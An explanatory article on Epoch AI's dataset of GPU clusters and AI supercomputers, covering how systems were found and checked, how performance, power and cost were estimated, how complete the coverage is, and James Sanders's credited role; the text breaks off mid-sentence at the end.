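# Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters and AI supercomputers, and James Sanders's part in it

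## What the dataset is, who made it and how systems were found

GPU Clusters is a public dataset of more than 500 large computing systems that can train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, released it in 2025 as AI Supercomputers, together with a paper on how fast such systems were growing. Each entry lists one system's chips, owner, location and the date it began operating, along with estimates of its speed, power demand and cost. Epoch AI has since renamed the dataset and marked it as deprecated in favour of a newer database of AI data centres.

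Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) counted 501 systems from 2019 to 2025 and 225 from before 2019 in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The files also retain 99 entries that fell below the size threshold or outside the definition, for a total of 825.

The computing power that developers use to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, mostly because they have built larger computing systems. Governments have reason to follow this growth because it matters where the systems are for national competitiveness and how much power they use for planning electricity grids. Yet in early 2025, no comprehensive public dataset specifically covered AI computing systems.

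### Why existing lists fell short

The Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers that dates from 1993, includes only machines whose owners choose to submit them. Cloud companies own many of the largest AI systems but have little reason to submit them, because running the benchmark takes a machine away from paid work and publishing the result gives competitors information. Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022, presumably to avoid American scrutiny and sanctions.

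The benchmark, LINPACK, is also a poor fit. It times a machine solving linear equations with 64-bit numbers, whereas AI models usually use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, for which recent chips have special circuits. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku. The two machines have similar LINPACK scores, at 5.6 × 10¹⁷ and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, but Fugaku has no AI chips, and with 8-bit numbers Eagle's theoretical speed is nearly seven times Fugaku's. Newer benchmarks such as MLPerf are closer to AI work, but few owners run them. *AI Supercomputers*, the dataset's original web page (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), gave this as a reason for recording no benchmark scores.

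Commercial databases, by contrast, are made for paying subscribers who want to know about today's market. SemiAnalysis and The Information track AI systems closely, and the research firm Omdia tracks chip shipments. These databases rarely cover historical trends, may leave out machines at universities and government laboratories, and usually don't include their sources or methods.

The Epoch team worked from public documents instead, so readers can trace entries for systems outside China to their sources. The dataset still shares the main weakness of the Top500, which is that it usually misses machines that companies don't disclose. The team estimates that it covers only 10–20% of existing capacity.

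### The authors and Sanders's documented role

Konstantin Pilz, the first author, was at Georgetown University and wrote for Epoch as a guest. According to his profile at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, he had earlier studied the governance of AI hardware at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Robi Rahman managed Epoch's databases of AI models, hardware and GPU clusters, and later moved to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Lennart Heim, who studies how computing power can be used to govern AI, listed his affiliations on the paper as Epoch and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

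James Sanders is the paper's second author. In a summary on Epoch's website, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues describe him as a data analyst at Epoch with a background in mathematics and economics and an interest in how AI might develop. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) credits him as one of the eleven people who collected the data and as one of the four who wrote the documentation, with Pilz, Rahman and Yafah Edelman.

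The published credits give no more detail than that. They are more specific for some other contributors. The paper thanks Luke Frymire for work on power estimates, Ben Cottier for work on costs, and Qiong Fang and Veronika Blablová for substantial help with data collection. The notes on individual systems in Epoch AI's published table are unsigned, including those written in the first person ("I will naively assume"). Sanders's signed work on the dataset is joint, and readers can't tell from it which entries or estimates were his.

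Sanders has since left Epoch for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, where he is a research associate. His CNAS staff profile also lists a mathematics degree from Rice University and a period as a quantitative trader. He has continued to write about the supply of computing power at CNAS, and is first author of its report *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), which argues that chip production had become the tightest limit on the expansion of AI computing. The report does not discuss the dataset's methods.

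### Chips, precision and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running AI models. Most of those in the dataset are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA, whose V100, A100 and H100 were in turn the most common chip between 2019 and 2024. Google designs its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications it can perform each second.

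That speed depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Pilz and colleagues compare high precision to writing a sum of money down to the cent, and low precision to rounding it to the nearest billion. Lower-precision numbers take up less memory and are quicker to work with. AI developers mostly trained models with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, switched to 16 bits late in that decade, and by 2025 seemed to be moving to 8. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits and about twice as many at 8 bits.

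The team calculated a whole system's performance by multiplying its number of chips by the maximum speed the manufacturer advertises for one chip. The result is a theoretical maximum that working systems never quite reach, whereas LINPACK scores, despite their faults, are measured. It can also mislead in comparisons between chips. AMD's MI300X has a higher theoretical speed than NVIDIA's H100, but SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training because of its software. NVIDIA's H20 has a seventh of the H100's raw computing power but matches it on some tasks that involve running a finished model, because its memory is fast.

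A system's size in H100-equivalents is its theoretical speed divided by that of a single H100, which allows machines with different chips to be compared. Epoch AI's table lists a planned Oracle cluster of 131,072 B200 chips at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, because the newer B200 has more than twice the H100's advertised speed. The result can depend on the numerical precision used. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an older chip that runs at the same speed with both counts for half as much in an 8-bit comparison.

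### Which systems qualify

A system counted as an AI supercomputer if it had suitable chips and, when it first ran, at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time.

Pilz and colleagues relied on an existing dataset of machine-learning hardware for the chips. If a chip was missing from it, they checked whether the chip supported the number formats common in AI training, whether it had dedicated matrix-multiplication circuits and high-bandwidth memory, and whether there was evidence that someone had used it to train a model in Epoch's separate dataset of notable AI models.

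For performance, they took the highest speed a system offered at 32, 16 or 8 bits and compared it with the leader's highest speed. The bar rose as hardware improved. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 V100s, so about 280 chips of that type were enough to qualify. By March 2025 the lead had passed to Colossus, the system that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. It had 200,000 H100s and H200s, and since the H200 has the same theoretical speed as the H100, its size in H100-equivalents was also 200,000. The threshold follows directly:

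0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000 H100-equivalents

That is about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The threshold was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024, so it more than doubled in about half a year.

For systems after 2024, Epoch AI's documentation replaces the paper's moving threshold with a fixed one of 1,000 H100s, which was 1% of the leading cluster at the end of 2024. The threshold is also fixed for systems before 2017, at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A cluster of 1,500 H100s that opened in March 2025 would therefore qualify under the documentation's rule but not the paper's, so some of any increase in small systems after the start of 2025 may come from the easier rule. Both rules also depend on Epoch knowing which system is the largest. If a company had secretly run a system twice the size of Colossus, the true 1% threshold would have been twice as high.

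Planned systems can enter the dataset too, if Epoch expects them to meet the requirements once they are running.

The definition also sets a physical boundary, counting chips as one system if they stand on a single continuous campus. The team considered three alternatives. Limiting a system to one building would have split systems whose chips work together across several buildings. A fixed radius, such as two or five miles, would have required precise locations, which the team did not have for most systems. The third option was to ignore distance and count any group of chips able to train a large model together. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained models across more than one campus, which favors this option, but applying it would have required knowing how each site's chips connect to one another and to other sites, and owners almost never publish that.

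Many announcements lack the detail needed to apply even the campus rule. The authors marked 20 entries as unclear under this rule and 8 as probably spread over several sites. They also recorded about 30,000 H20 chips that the Chinese developer DeepSeek likely owns, but left them out of the analysis because they could not tell whether the chips were in one place.

They were more lenient about networking. A cluster with connections too slow for efficient training could still qualify, on the grounds that its owner could replace the network for roughly 10–20% of the system's total cost. The dataset therefore includes machines that could become AI supercomputers as well as ones that already worked as AI supercomputers, so its later name, GPU Clusters, describes it better.

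### How the team searched

The first version of the dataset began with Google Alerts for the phrase "AI supercomputer", which ran from June 2023 to August 2024. The team then searched systematically with a program that queried Google one 12-day window at a time, from the start of 2019 to March 2025.

In each window the program ran nine searches. It collected the top 30 results for "AI supercomputer" and for "AI supercomputer cluster", and 10 or 20 for each of the others, which included "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster". This gave up to 160 results per window and about 30,000 over some 188 windows. Short windows make modest machines easier to find, because a report on one from 2019 is ranked only against other news from the same fortnight, not against the many articles about AI computing from 2024. The team added searches by country and year, such as "Albania AI supercomputer". For January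 2016 to January 2019 they ran a reduced search, with about 80% fewer terms, to find out which machines ranked in the top ten when the study period began.

The searches produced over 20,000 different web pages. A program extracted the text, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, listed every AI supercomputer each page mentioned, along with the number and type of its chips. The team prompted the model to flag systems without chip information and to describe unnamed ones by any identifying details it could find. After grouping the names and removing duplicates, the team had about 2,500 candidates.

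They then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a list of questions about each candidate to collect further sources. The questions covered the system's chips, dates, location, owner and users. They also covered whether several machines had roughly the same name and whether the system had existed in different versions, since either could lead to double counting. Finally, people checked the candidates by hand and added those that met the criteria.

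This order of work gave a person a chance to notice if GPT-4o misread a chip count or invented a system, but a system it overlooked in an article would go unnoticed unless it turned up elsewhere.

The team also looked for systems in other sources. Pilz and colleagues say the most significant were company announcements, Top500 entries with large numbers of GPUs, and Epoch's dataset of notable AI models. They also used MLPerf results, a website listing GPUs for rent, a project on countries' sovereign computing resources, and articles and newsletters that colleagues passed on. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. The team withheld the details of that search to protect its sources, because some Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports had later lost their content or begun to serve malware.

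Top500 entries usually state which accelerator chip a machine contains and how many accelerator cores it has in total, but the team wanted the number of chips. They calculated this by dividing the total by the known number of cores in each chip. For example, a machine with 800,000 accelerator cores, built from chips with 100 cores each, would contain 8,000 chips. They tested the method on Top500 machines whose chip counts they already knew, and considered every list from June 2014 to November 2024. They could then rate the machines they found in the Top500 by their AI chips, whatever their LINPACK scores.

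### What the checks covered

Epoch's staff gave more than 500 systems a second check, mainly those that were especially large for their time, most of the Chinese ones, and any outliers. These priorities make sense for a paper about trends among the largest machines, because one wrong entry near the top can shift a growth rate.

In both rounds, checking meant finding and comparing public documents about a system, not visiting sites or inspecting owners' records. Two articles that agree may repeat the same press release, and an announcement may be vague. Amazon's cloud division, for example, described clusters of "more than 4,000" A100s. In such cases the team made an estimate and explained it in the notes.

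Comparing a company's announced figures can expose a contradiction without showing which figure is wrong. For example, the French company Sesterce planned two data centres in eastern France with a combined 600 megawatts and 500,000 GPUs by 2028. The person who wrote the notes in Epoch AI's table saw that these figures were inconsistent if the GPUs were from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, as seemed very likely. The note-writer relied on the power figure and entered 150,000 chips for each site, or 300,000 in total instead of the announced 500,000.

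Epoch AI mentions only machine-learning papers, news articles, press releases and existing lists of supercomputers as sources. The paper does not list company filings or permits, and they played no systematic role. A few entries for planned systems cite companies' investor pages, but the pages cited are press releases, not regulatory filings. One is the announcement of a 250-megawatt lease by Applied Digital, a data-centre developer. Some information from filings or permits may have reached the dataset through news reports. Epoch AI used permits and satellite images as direct sources for its later database of AI data centres.

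## What each record contains and how performance, power and cost are estimated

Each record describes a cluster at one point in time, usually when it began operating. Owners often add chips later, and Epoch AI creates a new record if an upgrade raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips. It dates the new record to when the upgrade was completed. Two fields, "Builds Upon" and "Superseded by", link the older and newer records.

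xAI's Colossus has several records for this reason. Phase 1, from September 2024, has 100,000 H100s. Phase 2, from February 2025, has 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, which include the chips from Phase 1. Anyone who added the two records together would count 100,000 chips twice. To avoid this in their totals, Pilz and colleagues removed each older record from the date its successor began operating.

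The example in Epoch AI's guide to the fields is Frontier, a supercomputer that opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2022. The table below gives Frontier's value for each of the main fields and the share of records that have a value for that field. The shares are calculated from 482 records, all of which meet the conditions for the paper's main analysis.

| Field | Meaning | Frontier | Share filled |
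|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Running, planned or decommissioned | Existing | 100% |
| Certainty | How likely the cluster is to exist roughly as described | Confirmed | 100% |
| Single cluster? | Whether the chips form one system on one campus | Yes | 100% |
| Chip type | Main AI chip | AMD MI250X | 59% |
| Chip quantity | Number of main chips | 37,632 | 89% |
| Performance | Highest theoretical speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ operations per second | 95% |
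| Power capacity | Peak power | 40 MW | 88% |
| Hardware cost | Cost of the equipment in 2025 US dollars | $620 million | 80% |
| Owner | Owner of the hardware | US Department of Energy | 59% |
| Sector | Private, public or both | Public | 98% |
| Country | Where the hardware is | United States | 97% |
| Users | Main organisations using it | US government, academia, industry | 59% |
| First operational date | When at least 80% of it could run a workload | 30 May 2022 | 99% |
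| Sources | Links, mostly to archived web pages | Two Oak Ridge pages | 59% |

Only 59% of records have values for chip type, owner, users and sources. Epoch withholds these details for Chinese systems, which probably explains most of the gaps.

Most power and cost values are estimates. Of the 482 records, 422 have a power figure, but only 80 have one reported by a source. Similarly, 384 have a cost figure, but only 28 have one reported by a source. Chip counts are easier to trace because many records include a quotation of the passage used. For example, Frontier's record includes a quoted description of 9,408 computing nodes with four GPUs each, and a note showing the multiplication that gives 37,632 GPUs.

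### Status, certainty and duplicates

The status "Existing" means Epoch believes more than 80% of a cluster's GPUs are available. "Planned" covers everything from sites under construction to rumours, so readers also need the certainty field. In Epoch AI's published table, Colossus Phase 1 is "Confirmed", Phase 2, whose chip types come from a tweet, is "Likely", and a rumoured $200 billion Meta campus is "Unlikely". Epoch lowers the certainty when it has to estimate important details, but only 64 of the 482 records include a note explaining the rating.

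Some "Likely" ratings rest on little evidence. For example, Oracle announced in March 2023 that its network could connect up to 32,768 A100s. The person who wrote the record's note thought Oracle had probably built a cluster of that size, but found "little direct evidence for this". The dataset still lists the cluster as an existing system, and it ranks fourth in the world on its assigned date, in November 2023.

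Epoch also labels possible duplicates, which arise easily because a company may announce a cluster and later mention the same chips in a research paper without naming the cluster. For example, Meta mentions 16,384 H100s in its Llama 3.1 paper, and Epoch lists these as a possible duplicate of two known Meta clusters.

According to the field guide, Epoch applies the label when it sees more than a 20% chance that two entries describe the same system. The paper gives the threshold as 25%. The label goes on the entry with less information so that analysts can filter that entry out. Filtering at such a low threshold reduces the risk of double counting, but it also drops some entries that are more likely than not to be separate clusters.

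### Owners, users, locations and dates

The owner field lists the owner of the computing hardware, which may be a different company from the one that owns the building or rents the machine. For example, the record for OpenAI's planned Stargate cluster in Abilene, Texas, lists Oracle as the owner and includes Microsoft and OpenAI among the users. According to the record's note, Oracle leases the cluster to Microsoft, which rents it to OpenAI. A ranking by owner would count the chips as Oracle's, although the plan was for OpenAI to use them.

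Owners and users can also change after the date of a record. xAI is both owner and user in the record for Colossus Phase 2. In later data on the same site, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user.

The country field gives the hardware's physical location, regardless of the owner's nationality. The location field is filled in for 84% of records, but sometimes it only names a country. In those cases, the table's map coordinates mark a point near the middle of that country. For example, Microsoft's Eagle, several Oracle clusters and a cluster belonging to the AI company Imbue all share one point in northern Kansas, so a map of these coordinates would wrongly show a computing hub there.

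Owners rarely announce the day a cluster starts work, so Epoch normally enters the first date it can confirm as the operational date. Pilz and colleagues expect most of these dates to be a few weeks to a few months later than the real ones. For instance, the record for Colossus Phase 2 is dated 18 February 2025, although its note includes evidence that the system was running by 4 December 2024.

Recorded dates can also be too early, because companies sometimes announce systems before they are ready. For an Oracle cluster of 65,536 H200s, the notes give the first quarter of 2025 as a cautious estimate, but the date field contains 21 November 2024, around the time of Oracle's announcement.

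### Performance and H100-equivalents

Frontier's performance follows from its number of chips and the advertised speed of each:

37,632 × 3.83 × 10¹⁴ = 1.44 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The MI250X has the same theoretical speed at 16 and 8 bits, so this figure applies to both. Its size in H100-equivalents, however, depends on the precision. The dataset's field divides a system's highest speed by the H100's 8-bit speed:

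1.4413 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 7,283

In their table of the leading systems since 2019, Pilz and colleagues divide 16-bit speed by 16-bit speed instead:

1.4413 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 9.895 × 10¹⁴ = 14,566

Both methods give 200,000 for Colossus, so it is about 27 times the size of Frontier by the dataset's field but only 14 times by the paper's table.

The choice affects which system ranks as the largest. Microsoft's cluster for training GPT-4 had about 25,000 A100s, or roughly 7,900 H100-equivalents by either method. In the dataset, Frontier ranks second on its opening date, slightly behind Microsoft's cluster. But Frontier was nearly twice as fast at 16 bits, and the paper's table lists it as the leader in June 2022.

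The 16-bit figures are more useful for comparing how well the two machines could train models in 2022, because 8-bit training was not yet widespread. Pilz and colleagues use 16-bit performance for their main trends for the same reason. Epoch AI warns that H100-equivalents give only a general "sense" of size and work better for systems since about 2021 than for older ones.

The chip count itself may be an estimate. When a record has several possible totals, including one calculated from the system's reported speed, Epoch uses the largest, which may push counts up where sources disagree.

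If a source gives only a site's power capacity, the team sometimes estimates performance from it, using the efficiency of the chips it expects the owner to install. For systems several years away, whose chips don't exist yet, Epoch AI's *Estimation* assumes that performance per watt will keep improving by a factor of 1.26 a year. Many of the largest planned systems have performance figures estimated this way, often marked "very rough" in their notes.

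### Power

The power field gives peak power, which is what the cluster and its supporting equipment need when every chip is fully used. Pilz and colleagues had reported figures for 15% of systems. For the others they used this formula:

peak power = chip power × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

Chip power here is thermal design power, the manufacturer's rating for a chip running at full load. System overhead covers the rest of the computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, network switches and storage. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Multiplying by PUE adds the power used for cooling and the power lost in electrical conversion.

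Pilz and colleagues based the paper's overhead factor of 2.03 on NVIDIA's specifications for the DGX H100, a server with eight H100s. The PUE values are based on a 2024 report on American data centres by Shehabi and colleagues, who estimated that the 2023 average was 1.14 for specialised AI facilities and 1.43 for all data centres. Pilz and colleagues assumed that this gap of 0.29 was the same in every year, which gave them values falling from 1.31 in 2016 to 1.10 in 2025. They applied these values to systems worldwide.

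An H100 or H200 has a rating of 700 watts, so the calculation for Colossus Phase 2 is:

200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 MW

The paper rounds this to 300 MW. The later documentation cites the same server specifications but uses an overhead factor of 1.82, which lowers the result to about 280 MW. Epoch AI has since published that figure for Colossus, although the machine itself had not changed.

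A few reported figures allow a check on the two factors. For Frontier, which has a reported capacity of 40 MW, the formula gives 40.1 MW with the lower factor and about 44.7 MW with the higher one. For Colossus Phase 1, reported at 150 MW, it gives 143 and 159 MW, so both are off by about the same amount. For the second phase of Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, even the lower factor gives 15.3 MW, above the reported 11.9 MW. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that using a single overhead factor for all chips is a weakness and recommend separate factors for different types of chip.

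They checked the formula by comparing calculated and reported power across all the systems that had both, and found a correlation of 0.97. This shows that the formula is good at telling large systems from small ones, but the estimates could still be too high or too low on average, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged. If three clusters reported 1, 10 and 100 MW and the formula gave 2, 20 and 200 MW, the correlation would be perfect although every estimate was double the reported figure. Replacing 2.03 with 1.82 cuts every calculated value by about 10%, which also has no effect on the correlation. The average ratio of calculated to reported power would be a better test of this bias.

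The wide range of sizes also helps produce a high correlation. When some systems need a hundred times as much power as others, an error of 20 or 30% in each estimate barely lowers the correlation.

The reported figures are also an imperfect standard. Some owners may count only the computing equipment, while others include cooling and electrical losses. The Top500 list gives average power during its benchmark, so the team multiplied those figures by 1.5, the typical ratio of peak to average power in systems with both figures, and then by PUE. A Top500 machine listed at 4 MW in 2022 would therefore have a "reported" peak of about 7 MW, which depends partly on the team's own assumptions.

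In other records, the chip count is estimated from the power figure. Nebius, a cloud company, announced a 300 MW data centre in New Jersey, and the note-writer estimated from this that it would hold 150,000 chips. The formula then gives a power estimate of 360 MW for those chips. The rough agreement between the two power figures is not evidence for the formula, because the chip count was derived from the announced power.

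Peak power is also a poor measure of how much electricity a cluster uses, because average consumption is usually a fraction of the peak. The paper compares Colossus with 250,000 American households by dividing the cluster's peak power by a household's average consumption of 1.23 kilowatts, so the number of households that use as much electricity as Colossus is probably lower.

### Hardware cost

The cost field covers chips, servers and networking, but not the building, electricity or maintenance. Where no source reports a cost, the team estimates one:

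hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The chip price is the latest one known from before the cluster began operating. The factor of 1.64 converts the price of the chips to the price of complete servers. Ben Cottier and colleagues derived it in earlier work by comparing server and chip prices for three generations of NVIDIA hardware, where they found ratios between 1.54 and 1.69. The factor of 1.23 adds the network between servers, which they estimated at 19% of the final cost. The last factor is a 15% discount for bulk buyers. Together, the three factors put a cluster's estimated cost at about 1.71 times the undiscounted price of its chips.

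Frontier's calculated cost of $967 million implies a price of about $15,000 per chip in 2025 dollars, or $564 million for all 37,632 chips. Adding servers brings the total to about $925 million, and adding networking brings it to $1.14 billion. The discount then reduces it to $967 million. The reported cost was $600 million, or $620 million in 2025 dollars. If that figure covers the same equipment, the estimate is 56% too high.

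A larger discount could account for the difference, since the formula would match the reported cost if the buyer had received about 45% off. That is plausible for a national laboratory. Pilz and colleagues cite a trade-press report suggesting that Oak Ridge paid close to half price for the GPUs in Summit, its earlier supercomputer. They chose 15% as a general figure partly because it brought their estimates closest to reported costs, so agreement with those costs does not independently test the formula.

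Frontier is one of several public systems for which Epoch AI's table has both a calculated and a reported cost:

| System | Calculated cost | Reported cost (2025 dollars) | Calculated ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, United States | $967 million | $620 million | 1.6 |
| Alps Phase 2, Switzerland | $490 million | $120 million | 4.1 |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | $220 million | $240 million | 0.9 |
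| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | $250 million | $280 million | 0.9 |

The estimates for the Japanese and British systems are close to the reported costs, while the one for Alps is about four times the reported cost. Reported costs can be misleading, because they may be planned contract values or include several years of operation. Pilz and colleagues judge that the true cost lies within a factor of about three of their estimate in 90% of cases. For Colossus, which they put at $7 billion, that means a range of about $2.3 billion to $21 billion.

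This range is hard to narrow because only 28 of the 482 records have a reported cost, and most of those systems are public. Companies seldom publish what they paid, and the figures in circulation may be guesses. For example, news reports put the cost of a Tesla cluster with 10,000 H100s at $300 million. The note-writer suspected that someone had multiplied the number of chips by $30,000, and Epoch did not enter the figure as a reported cost.

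Epoch uses the reported cost where there is one and a formula otherwise, so the cost field mixes reported and estimated figures. The dataset lists Colossus at more than 11 times the cost of Frontier, but the ratio would be about seven if both costs came from the formula.

Google did not sell its TPUs, so they had no market price. The team estimated one by comparing their performance and manufacturing cost with those of similar NVIDIA chips. Based on that estimate, the dataset lists a hardware cost of $300 million for a Google cluster of 32,768 TPUs in Oklahoma. The formula's discount for bulk buyers has no clear meaning here, because Google was using chips it had designed itself.

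## How much the data cover and which findings they support

The paper's conclusions depend on which systems the team analysed as well as on how accurately it described them. The file has 825 entries, but the team removed 355 of them before calculating any results:

| Entries removed | Number | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Marked "Exclude" | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicates | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly a single cluster | 36 | 598 |
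| Certainty lower than "Likely" | 15 | 583 |
| Planned | 113 | 470 |

Of the 99 excluded entries, 85 were too small and 14 were excluded for other reasons, such as unsuitable chips. The count of 36 entries that were not clearly single clusters is hard to explain, because the paper elsewhere counts only 28 with that label.

Of the 470 systems left, 389 began operating in 2019 or later, fewer than the 500 that the paper's abstract gives for 2019 to 2025. The team used all 470 to work out how computing power was divided among countries and between companies and governments. It calculated growth rates from only 57 systems, which ranked in the world's top ten at 16-bit precision and began operating between January 2019 and March 2025.

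A growth rate for the top ten can be right even if the dataset lacks thousands of smaller clusters, but a country's share can be right only if the dataset misses about the same proportion in every country.

### Four tests of coverage

The estimate that the dataset covers 10–20% of capacity comes from four comparisons with outside figures.

One way the team estimated coverage was to compare the dataset with the number of chips manufacturers have made. The running systems in the dataset contain about 830,000 H100s and H200s, and public estimates of production up to the end of 2024 range from 2.5 to 4.5 million. The team put coverage at 20–37%, but these rounded numbers give 18–33%, so it may have used a slightly higher count for the percentages. Coverage is about 12% for the A100 and 18% for AMD's MI300 series, but under 4% for Google's TPUs (about 95,000 of at least 4 million). For all chip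 types together, the team found 1.2 million of 9.6–13.1 million, or 9–13%.

This total counts every chip equally. An H100 has more than three times the 16-bit speed of a TPU v4, the most common TPU in the dataset, so the dataset probably covers a somewhat larger share of computing power than of chips.

The dataset's coverage differs between chips because NVIDIA and AMD sell to many customers and gain from publicity about successful projects, while Google mostly uses its TPUs itself. The team also searched for V100, A100 and H100 clusters by name, which may have raised coverage of those chips a little.

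The team then compared its records with reports of how many H100s and similar chips eight companies owned at the end of 2024. It had found 43% of Meta's (149,000 of 350,000), 14–25% of Microsoft's, 5% of Google's H100s, 3% of ByteDance's, and none of Apple's. Coverage of all eight companies together was 14–16%, but Meta accounted for 44% of the chips found, and coverage without it would be 9–11%.

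The paper's summary puts coverage of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, at 10%, as does Epoch AI's documentation, but the paper's table of companies puts it at 0%. The discrepancy probably comes from a cluster of 20,000 H100s that AWS announced in 2023. AWS reportedly had 200,000 H100s, so counting that cluster would give 10%. The team left it out of the analysis because AWS had not said whether the chips were on one campus.

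For China, the team could compare the dataset with a national total from the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC). The dataset covered 14% of IDC's figure for 16-bit performance in 2020, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. These shares are all within the 10–20% range, but the doubling in 2024 affects trends in the data. IDC's total grew 1.7-fold that year, while Chinese capacity in the dataset grew 3.5-fold because coverage also improved.

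Finally, the team looked for the systems used for the 25 largest AI training runs known in March 2025. It matched 12 of them, some less reliably than others. In three cases, the team knew of the system only from reports about the training run. In three others, it had found a suitable cluster but had no confirmation that the developer used it. Three more matches are for Llama models, each of which Meta trained on one of the same two clusters. The 13 unmatched runs include GPT-4o and all three Claude models on the list.

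Despite those weaknesses, the comparison suggests that the dataset covers the biggest systems better than the rest, since about half of the largest runs had a match, much more than 10–20%.

### Chinese systems

The public file includes full records for systems outside China and Hong Kong. For Chinese systems, Epoch AI removed the names and links and rounded the figures to one significant digit. It keeps the originals private. Epoch AI says it did this to protect its sources and to make owners less likely to remove information. It was responding to reports that Chinese institutions had become less open after American think tanks wrote about them. Some trusted researchers may get the full data on request.

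Rounding can change a value by a third. A system with 14,900 chips appears as 10,000, and one with 15,000 appears as 20,000. In the table Epoch AI published with its chart of national shares, two Chinese systems are both listed at 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, but one is listed at 10,000 H100-equivalents and the other at 20,000, presumably because Epoch rounded each field separately.

The missing names and links are a greater loss than the rounding, because rounding errors partly cancel out in a national total. Without names and links, an outsider can't check whether a system exists, whether two entries describe the same one, or how the team interpreted a vague announcement. Chinese sources are often vague. Some give one total for a computing zone with several campuses. Others give a speed without the numerical precision, or a number of server racks instead of chips.

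These habits also explain why coverage of China looks close to zero in one test and similar to American coverage in another. The analysis includes none of the roughly 1 million H20s that NVIDIA sold in China, and only about 2,000 of at least 200,000 A800s and H800s, two earlier models for the Chinese market. (The paper's summary gives coverage of all these chips as about 2%, but 2,000 out of 1.2 million is less than 0.2%.) Yet the dataset covers 10–20% of China's total computing performance. If a city announces a centre with a speed of 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and doesn't name the chips, the team can add it to the national total but not to the count for any type of chip.

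Chinese owners have reasons to keep their systems secret. American sanctions often followed supercomputer announcements in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 restricted chips into China in 2024. But the authors argue that secrecy has not reduced their coverage. The number of Chinese systems they added fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024, and the comparison with IDC shows no lasting decline. Readers can check the Chinese total only through that comparison, which depends on IDC's estimate being right.

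*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, also lists deliberate underreporting by some governments among its limitations, with gaps especially for projects in China.

### Growth rates

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled about every year. The paper gives these annual growth factors for the 57 top-ten systems:

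| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit) | 2.54× | 2.35–2.74 |
| Number of chips | 1.60× | 1.45–1.78 |
| Performance per chip | 1.60× | 1.49–1.71 |
| Power | 1.95× | 1.77–2.15 |
| Hardware cost | 1.92× | 1.76–2.11 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43 |

More chips and faster chips contributed equally to the growth in performance, since 1.60 × 1.60 is 2.56.

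The 2.5-fold annual rate is for the top ten as a group. The performance of the single fastest system grew about 1.9-fold a year, with Colossus in March 2025 57 times as fast as Summit, the leader in January 2019. Summit was far ahead at the start of the period and was still in first place in June 2020.

The intervals show how closely the 57 systems follow a steady trend, but they don't account for systems the team never found. If the team missed a similar proportion of leading systems each year, the growth rates would still be about right. The true rates would be higher if companies became more secretive about their largest clusters, and lower if they became more eager to publicize them. Some of the 13 unmatched training runs probably used clusters that belong in the top ten, which is a reason for caution about the growth rates.

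Data on AI models give some independent support for the dataset's growth rate. The computing power used to train the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Training runs also became 1.4-fold longer each year, so the performance of the systems needed to grow about 3.0-fold a year (4.2 ÷ 1.4). The leading company-owned systems in the dataset grew 3.0-fold a year, measured at the highest speed they offered at any of the three precisions. When the team estimated the required performance for each training run, it got growth of 3.4-fold a year, which is not significantly different from 3.0 (p = 0.18). This comparison would probably have revealed a large error in the dataset's growth rate.

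The same missing systems would affect the trends in power and cost. Errors in the formulas matter less for growth than for individual estimates, because a formula that overestimated every system's cost by 20% would leave the growth rate unchanged. An error that grew or shrank over time would change the growth rate, and the team used the same allowance for servers and networking in every year.

### Private and public ownership

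Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. Epoch AI later published intervals for the shares in May 2025:

| Owner | Share | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 80% | 69–87% |
| Public | 9% | 5–16% |
| Public and private | 11% | 5–18% |

Epoch calculated these by bootstrapping, drawing 1,000 random samples from the 427 clusters with enough data and working out the shares in each. This shows how much the result depends on a few very large clusters. It can't correct for company clusters being harder to find, which they are because governments and universities publish more about theirs. The true private share is therefore probably higher than 80%.

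The authors suggest that, for the same reason, their data may understate the shift to private ownership. That does not follow if companies were just as secretive in 2019. Suppose the dataset had always included half of all public capacity and 15% of private capacity, and ignore mixed ownership. A recorded private share of 40% in 2019 would then mean:

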